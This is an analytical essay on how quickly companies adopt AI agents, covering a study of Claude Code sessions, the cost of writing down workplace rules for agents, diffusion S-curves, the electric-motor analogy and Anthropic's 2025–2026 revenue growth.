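Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

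Claude read each session and rated how well the person understood the task. The rating did not depend on programming skill, so an accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules a Python script for reconciling accounts had to enforce. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for people rated intermediate or higher. Success counted as verified if the transcript contained firm evidence, such as a passed test or the user's confirmation. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code written 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

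A typical request from an expert also led to about 12 actions by Claude, compared with about five for a novice. A programming background mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs.

These figures suggest that the clerk could direct an agent well without much technical training. But part of the link between expertise and success may come from how Anthropic measured them. Claude rated people's expertise partly by whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them, so someone whose session went badly for other reasons could look like a novice. Experts may also be more likely to ask for tests, which would make their successes easier to verify. Anthropic compared sessions with similar kinds of work and similar value, which rules out some other explanations but not these two.

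The study also doesn't separate knowledge of a field from knowledge of an employer. An accountant who has just changed jobs knows how to reconcile accounts, but not whom her new company expects her to call.

Leaving knowledge in people's heads avoids the work of capturing it and keeps it reasonably up to date, but every job then needs some of their attention, which had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The best choice depends on how often the knowledge is needed. Suppose writing down and testing a rule takes two hours, and keeping it current takes another hour each year. Without the rule, the agent has to ask someone, which takes five minutes each time.

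| How often the rule matters | Time saved each year | Time for upkeep each year |
|---|---|---|
| Every working day | About 21 hours | 1 hour |
| Once a quarter | 20 minutes | 1 hour |

Writing down the daily rule saves as much time as it takes within six weeks. Writing down the quarterly rule never does, though it might still be worthwhile if a mistake would be very expensive. The agent still needs to know when to ask, but a single line could be enough, such as "check with accounts before paying any building contractor". Such a line can cover many rare rules, including some that the clerk has forgotten to mention.

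### Rules that go out of date

Upkeep may take more than an hour a year. The accuracy of Anthropic's agent on test questions fell from about 95% to about 65% within a month of launch, because the company's data kept changing while the skills stayed the same.

Accuracy can fall this fast even if each fact is fairly stable. Suppose an answer depends on ten facts, and each has a 3% chance of changing in a given month. The chance that all ten are still correct after a month is:

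0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

If every outdated fact led to a wrong answer, an agent that began at 95% would be down to about 70%.

Anthropic responded by storing the skills alongside the definitions of the data. If an employee changes a definition without changing a skill, software now flags this before the change takes effect. About 90% of changes to the data's structure include an edit to a skill. Meta has agents recheck its guides every few weeks, and warns that an outdated guide is worse than none.

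Both companies can do this because the changes happen in software that another program can watch. But in an accounts department, a change might begin when a supplier calls to say it has a new owner. Someone then has to remember that an agent depends on the old arrangement.

People can maintain a rule more easily if they know the reason for it. The finance director might want the call because the contractor once billed the company twice for the same job. If the payment system now blocks duplicate invoices, the call may be unnecessary. But nobody could tell that from a record that contains only "call before paying", and a model trained on past payments would have even less information. An interviewer should therefore ask why a rule exists and what would make it unnecessary, and put both answers in the file.

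### Why staff might not help

*Hivemind* attributes most unshared knowledge to a lack of time and opportunity, but it also cites research that found that hiding knowledge deliberately is widespread. The causes included competition between colleagues, a feeling of owning one's knowledge, and hostile treatment at work.

The customer-support study shows how sharing knowledge can hurt the best workers. Their chats were the most valuable training material, but the tool helped them least. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20–40% of a typical worker's pay, and warned that the company might raise its targets if too many people met them. Top performers might then find it harder to earn a bonus because their methods had made everyone else faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay, so they couldn't tell whether this happened.

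How much choice workers have about sharing what they know depends on the method. The support workers' chats were already on file, so the developer could train on them without asking the workers to explain anything. An interview gives the senior clerk much more control over what she shares. An employer that expects resistance may therefore prefer records and recordings to interviews, even though they leave out the reasons behind workers' decisions.

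Using records without people's help can still cause problems later. The best support workers increasingly accepted the tool's suggestions, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. If they stop finding their own solutions, future versions of the model will have fewer good examples to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no sign of this during their study, but they suggest companies may need to pay people for helping to train a model. One manager told them that some contact centres already have highly skilled workers review the AI's suggestions and write better ones.

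How a company pays for this knowledge would matter too. If it paid the senior clerk for each rule, she could supply dozens of trivial ones. It could instead ask her to mark old repair bills and explain her doubts, then give her a share of the padded charges the agent caught over the following years. She would earn more by teaching the agent well, but she would probably want a written promise that the payments would continue if the company no longer needed her.

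## Will the gap close slowly and then quickly?

If the senior clerk agrees to teach the agent, her company might have it handle all repair bills within a year, and its competitors might soon do the same. Adoption would then speed up. But the gap between what agents can do and what companies use them for could still widen, because the agents would also be improving.

Suppose a company has 1,000 hours of office work a week. The table shows how many of those hours agents could handle and how many the company gives them.

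| Year | Agents could do | Agents do | Unused | Share of capability in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 10 | 190 | 5% |
| 2 | 350 | 30 | 320 | 9% |
| 3 | 500 | 80 | 420 | 16% |
| 4 | 600 | 200 | 400 | 33% |
| 5 | 650 | 400 | 250 | 62% |

Adoption speeds up throughout, since the company hands over 20 more hours in the second year, then 50, 120 and 200 more. Yet the number of unused hours rises until the third year, because capability grows by 150 hours a year and use grows by less. The share of capability in use rises from the start, so in the second year the gap is widening in hours but narrowing as a share of capability.

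In December 2025, Patel described a pattern similar to the early years of this table. He wrote that models were becoming more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect powerful AI soon, but more useful only at the rate predicted by people who expect it later. He was "moderately bearish" about the near future and "explosively bullish" about the long term.

### Corn, coal and the S-curve

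Economists usually describe the spread of a technology, or diffusion, with an S-shaped curve. Zvi Griliches fitted such curves in 1957 to the share of American corn land that farmers planted with hybrid seed. Edwin Mansfield applied the same idea in 1961 to twelve innovations in coal mining, steel, brewing and railways. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, adoption at any moment grows at the rate:

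*r* × *f* × (1 − *f*)

Here *f* is the share of firms that have adopted the technology and *r* is a constant. When few firms have adopted it, the others have few examples to learn from. When nearly all have, hardly any are left to join. If *r* is 0.8 a year, the growth rates are:

- at 10% adoption, 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.072, or about 7 percentage points a year
- at 50%, 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20, or 20 points a year
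- at 90%, about 7 points a year again

At that rate, adoption takes about five and a half years to go from 10% to 90%. Iowa's farmers took around four years to do this with hybrid corn. But some of the innovations Mansfield studied took 20 years or more to reach all the major firms in their industry, so "slowly and then quickly" can describe a change that takes four years or one that takes decades.

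Like AI agents, hybrid corn had to be adapted to the place where it was used. Seed that did well in Iowa could do badly in Alabama, so breeders developed varieties for each area, starting where they expected to sell the most. But one new variety could serve thousands of neighbouring farms, while an agent's rule about phoning the finance director serves one company.

Adoption can also follow an S-curve without anyone learning from anyone else. The economic historian Paul David explained the spread of mechanical reapers in the American Midwest by farm size. A reaper was worth its price only on a farm that grew enough grain, and as labour became more expensive relative to reapers, they became worthwhile on smaller farms. If medium-sized farms are the most common, adoption is fastest when reapers become worthwhile for them. Agents may spread in a similar way. An engagement that costs $1 million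 makes sense only for a big company, but one that cost $20,000 could suit a firm with 50 employees.

The share of suitable work done by agents can accelerate more sharply than the share of firms using them. Suppose the share of firms using agents and the share of suitable work each of those firms hands over both follow the logistic curve above. When both shares are 10%, agents do 1% of all suitable work, and that figure grows by about 1.4 percentage points a year. When both are 50%, agents do 25% of the work, and the figure grows by 20 points a year. But firms that start later would have handed over less of their work, which would smooth out some of this acceleration.

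### Where will the curve stop?

The early part of an S-curve doesn't show its ceiling, the share of firms that will ever adopt. In the Census Bureau's survey, the share of American businesses using AI rose from 17.3% to 25.0% in about a year. The table shows three logistic curves that pass through both points.

| Ceiling | Autumn 2027 | Autumn 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of firms | 35% | 57% |
| 40% of firms | 31% | 38% |
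| 30% of firms | 28% | 30% |

The fastest growth is still more than two years away on the first curve but has already passed on the other two. The results between the two points are little help in choosing among the curves, because all three were within about one percentage point of one another in the spring of 2026.

Businesses' forecasts cover only the next six months. In Census Bureau surveys from December 2025 to May 2026, between 20% and 23% of businesses expected to be using AI six months later, so the 25% using AI in early November was slightly more than they had predicted. But in the information sector, where 39.7% already used AI, only about 42% expected to by the autumn. Adoption there may have been leveling off far below 100%, or the remaining firms may not have made plans yet.

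The ceiling on adoption can also rise. Griliches estimated ceilings below 100% for some states where hybrid corn was less profitable. When the economist Robert Dixon returned to the data in 1980, nearly all American corn was hybrid, including in those states, because better seed had made it worth planting there. Better or cheaper models could raise the ceiling for agents in the same way, and a curve fitted to today's figures would not predict that rise.

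### The last steps of a job

Gains can also accelerate within a single company. Suppose a job has ten steps that each take a person an hour, and an agent can do some of them almost instantly. Automating five steps cuts the job to about five hours, which makes it about twice as fast. Automating four more cuts it to about one hour, or about ten times as fast as it was originally.

| Steps people still do | Hours per job | Speed compared with before |
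|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1× |
| 5 | 5 | 2× |
| 2 | 2 | 5× |
| 1 | 1 | 10× |

Each step the agent takes over saves one hour, so the wage savings grow steadily. The number of jobs one person can handle grows faster with each step, but that helps only if the company has more jobs to do. Checking also reduces the gain. If a person spends 15 minutes checking each of the nine automated steps, the job takes 3.25 hours and the speed-up falls from tenfold to about threefold.

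Amodei gave a real example in *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 interview with Patel. He said AI was already writing 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic, but he put the overall speed-up from coding models at only 15–20%. If writing code had been 90% of the work and had become instantaneous, the company would have worked ten times as fast. A 20% speed-up means the same work took only about 17% less time. Amodei's figures were impressions, not measurements. He thought the speed-up had been about 5% six months earlier, and expected it to keep growing as Anthropic removed the remaining obstacles. He cited Amdahl's law, which is computer scientists' name for the arithmetic in the table.

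An increase in reliability can produce a similar jump. Suppose an agent does all ten steps itself, and the job succeeds only if every step is right. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the job 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the job 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% of the time.

Now suppose briefing the agent and checking its result take six hours, and an employee redoes the whole ten-hour job whenever the agent fails. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time, the company saves nothing on average. At 90%, it saves three hours a job. Raising the success rate of each step by four percentage points therefore makes the agent worth using, so a company might ignore several generations of steadily improving models and then suddenly want the next one.

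Amodei said that some abilities must reach a certain level of reliability before companies can depend on them. His example was computer use, in which an agent operates ordinary programs through the screen. He recalled that scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in fifteen months.

Real mistakes aren't independent, though. An agent that doesn't know about the call to the finance director will get that step wrong every time, so it has no chance of paying the contractor correctly, however good it is at the other nine steps. A better model makes a sudden difference only if someone has told the agent the rules it needs or it can find them itself.

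### Electric motors in factories

The electric motor is the best-known example of a technology whose benefits came late. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) compares it with office computers, which at the time seemed to have done little for productivity. Power stations opened in American cities in the early 1880s, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. They took roughly another twenty years to reach half.

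A typical steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, with belts running down to the machines. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts. This saved some energy but left the work much as before. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. A manager could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the others. With no heavy shafts to support, builders could make lighter, single-story factories.

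Owners had good reasons to wait. A factory that still worked was expensive to replace, electricity took time to become cheap, and few architects and engineers knew how to design the new kind of factory. Productivity growth in American manufacturing rose sharply in the 1920s, and David estimated that the increase in electric motors statistically accounted for about half of that acceleration.

A company that gives its clerks a chatbot and changes nothing else is like a factory that switched to electric power but kept its shafts. People who can fit agents to a company's work are scarce, as experienced factory designers were. But the timetable may be different. The economist Jack Triplett argued in 1999 that the delay with electric power was a poor guide to computers, because computer prices had fallen far faster. Most offices need no new wiring for AI, and a company can change a payment process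 without replacing its building.

The logistic formula allows a rough comparison. If the share of factory power that came from motors rose from 5% to 50% in twenty years, *r* was about 0.15 a year. The Census figures imply an *r* of about 0.47 for AI, roughly three times as much, if every firm will eventually use it. This overstates AI's relative speed, because the Census counts firms with any AI use, while the factory figures measure the extent of use.

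Electric motors did much the same thing in 1920 as in 1900, so a factory owner could plan around them. A company that redesigns its invoicing around this year's agents may have to do it again when the next ones can handle the exceptions too, so some managers will reasonably wait. The comparison with electricity is also subject to selection bias, because economists chose it knowing that electricity eventually transformed factories. Technologies that end up disappointing also spread slowly at first, and their early adoption figures can look the same.

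### What could make adoption speed up

Automating the specialists' own work would let them reach more companies, though learning how each company works would still take time. New companies could avoid some of that work. Chatterji and colleagues cite research by Kim and Koning, which found that startups built around AI are smaller, flatter and more dependent on engineers than comparable firms. Such a startup has no old processes to map or outdated manuals to correct, and it can write its rules down for agents to use as it makes them.

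Customers could then get the benefits of agents from new firms, without their old suppliers changing at all. How fast this happens depends on how quickly the new firms win business. If they take 2% of the old firms' remaining business each year, they will have about 18% of the original total after ten years. At 10% a year, they will have about 65%. New factories helped electrification in the same way, since their owners had no shafts to scrap. But a startup still has to learn what its customers want, and a new insurer lacks the decades of claims data that an old one could give its agents.

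Patel expects an explosive change eventually because of shared learning. If agents could learn on the job and combine what they had learned, a lesson from one office could reach every other office at once. But he also expects diminishing returns. In his example, the first thousand agents working as consultants would each learn a great deal, the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth might encounter almost nothing new. The remaining exceptions would presumably be peculiar to a single company, and its competitors shouldn't see those anyway.

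Patel gives another reason for a late surge. He argues that the best office workers add far more value than average ones, so comparing models with the average employee overstates the models' value. If models later match the best workers, their value could rise abruptly. This seems more likely in research or investment than in accounts, where the best clerks have less room to outperform average ones.

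Large companies also have procedures that better models won't remove. Amodei said that individual programmers and young startups adopt a product such as Claude Code many months before a large food company does. The large company's lawyers and security staff have to approve it. Its leaders must then decide whether $50 million is a sensible price and explain to managers two levels down how 3,000 programmers will start using it. He added that some companies were taking shortcuts in their usual purchasing process because the product was so useful. These procedures can explain a delay of months or a year, but not one of decades.

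Cost may be a more lasting limit. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes an executive who fears that companies will switch to cheaper models, and repeats a consultant's story that one client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. That would be about an eighth of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the spring quarter, so the story may be exaggerated. High bills slow adoption if companies respond by using agents less, but not if they move the same work to a cheaper model, which only reduces the original developer's revenue.

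### Years or decades?

Amodei and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor all reject the idea that AI will transform companies overnight, but Amodei disagrees with the other two about how long it will take. He told Patel that models' abilities are growing at a fast exponential rate, and that their use across the economy is too, slightly behind. He called this "fast adoption, but not infinitely fast". He guessed that within one to three years there would be a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning many copies of an AI that matches top experts, and that AI companies' revenue would reach trillions of dollars one or two years later, or five at most.

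Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separated progress in AI methods from the slower work of building products, getting people to use them and reorganising work around them. They argued that people, organisations and institutions can change only so fast, citing electrification as one example. They also warned against measuring adoption by the number of users. One survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but their use came to only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

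Anthropic's revenue is the best public evidence of how fast companies' spending on AI has grown since. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. The other quarters in the table come from *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. The figure for the last quarter of 2025 is the year's total minus revenue for the first nine months.

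| Quarter | Revenue | Increase | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | | |
| October–December 2025 | $2.0 billion | $0.7 billion | 48% |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $2.7 billion | 132% |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.8 billion | 144% |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $5.4 billion | 47% |

In February, Amodei had guessed that revenue growth would slow somewhat during the year. It did in the third quarter, when revenue grew by fewer dollars than in the second. If revenue is following an S-curve, that would mean the fastest growth was over.

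One quarter is weak evidence of that. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off the increase, according to Nolan, though it would have been smaller than the second quarter's even without them. Growth was also 48% in the last quarter of 2025, just before it took off, so a forecast extrapolated from that quarter would have been badly wrong. Anthropic was paying significantly more for computing power on short-term contracts than on long ones, which it would have been unlikely to do if customers were running out of uses for its models. Even growth of 47% a quarter multiplies revenue by 4.7 in a year.

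Later figures suggest a further slowdown. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose about 23%, from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October. Anthropic predicts slower growth in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, and MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) quotes the prospectus's warning that revenue might not grow at all. But companies have to warn investors about risks, so Anthropic's spending commitments are more informative. It has committed $447.5 billion to computing and infrastructure by the end of 2030, or a little over $100 billion a year. To pay for that, it will need annual revenue well above the third quarter's rate of $68 billion, but not in the trillions.

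Patel's forecast now looks too cautious, at least about revenue. In December 2025, he expected AI models to be earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, but Anthropic alone could pass $100 billion a year in 2027 even if its growth slowed sharply.

Other figures in the prospectus fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument better. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that half of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue, pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, but spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it in the third quarter. Even if agents cost only a twentieth as much as people, that spending would buy work that would cost less than 2% of the companies' expenses if people did it. These companies may also use other developers' models, but agents can't yet be doing much of the work the companies pay for.

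Both sides would expect rapid growth from a very small base at this stage, so the 2026 figures don't settle the disagreement, but the next few years could. Suppose AI would transform a large company by the time it made up 5% of expenses, which is fifty times the present maximum. Spending would reach that level in about two and a half years at the third quarter's growth rate, in five to six years if it doubled each year, and in about fifteen years if it grew 30% a year. Amodei's view requires growth to stay close to the third quarter's rate even as spending becomes very large.

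### Why the measures disagree

Over roughly the past year, the share of American firms using AI rose by less than half, the text that OpenAI's large customers generated grew sevenfold in nine months, and Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold. All three can be accurate, because a developer's revenue from companies is:

number of firms × tokens per firm × price per token

The table shows an imaginary developer whose customers each use six times as many tokens as the year before, at a 40% lower price. In this example, newer agents use three times as many tokens per task because they check their own work.

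| Measure | First year | Second year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 100 | 125 | 1.25-fold |
| Tasks completed | 10,000 | 25,000 | 2.5-fold |
| Revenue | $1,000 | $4,500 | 4.5-fold |
| Tokens | 100 million | 750 million | 7.5-fold |

Of these measures, the number of tasks is the closest to the amount of work companies hand over to agents, but nobody publishes it. Counting only firms would make adoption look slow, and counting only tokens would make it look three times as fast as it was.

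Revenue is better evidence of use than a count of subscriptions. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use, and that many can cut back or leave with little notice. They are unlikely to keep paying large bills for agents that nobody uses, though they could still be paying for work of little value.

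But revenue is a poor measure of how widely companies use AI agents. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Fried. Sacra reports that 74% of revenue over the year to September came from about 11,900 customers who each paid at least $100,000, and the rest came from some 40 million smaller customers. Some large customers also build Claude into products they sell to other companies, so one account can represent thousands of firms or only one firm's programmers.

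Most of the growth seems to have come from existing customers. Sacra estimates Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier now pay about nine times as much. If that figure covers all customers, those who were already paying in the summer of 2025 supplied roughly three quarters of the revenue in the summer of 2026. This would explain how revenue could grow twelvefold while the number of firms using AI grew much less.

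Some of Anthropic's revenue isn't evidence of adoption. Anthropic estimated that 5–7% of it came from customers who were breaking its rules. Fried notes that some outside experts think many of these customers were querying Claude on a huge scale to train their own models. Anthropic has also been winning business from OpenAI, and a company that switches adds to Anthropic's revenue without using more AI.

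None of these measures shows whether the gap is closing, because none includes what the models could have done. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, found that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from models no more than six months old, so existing customers evidently switch to better models quickly. Switching takes little more than choosing a new name from a list. Handing over a new kind of work takes longer, and each new model adds to the work customers could hand over. The gap might therefore close soonest if the models stopped improving for a few years and companies had time to catch up.
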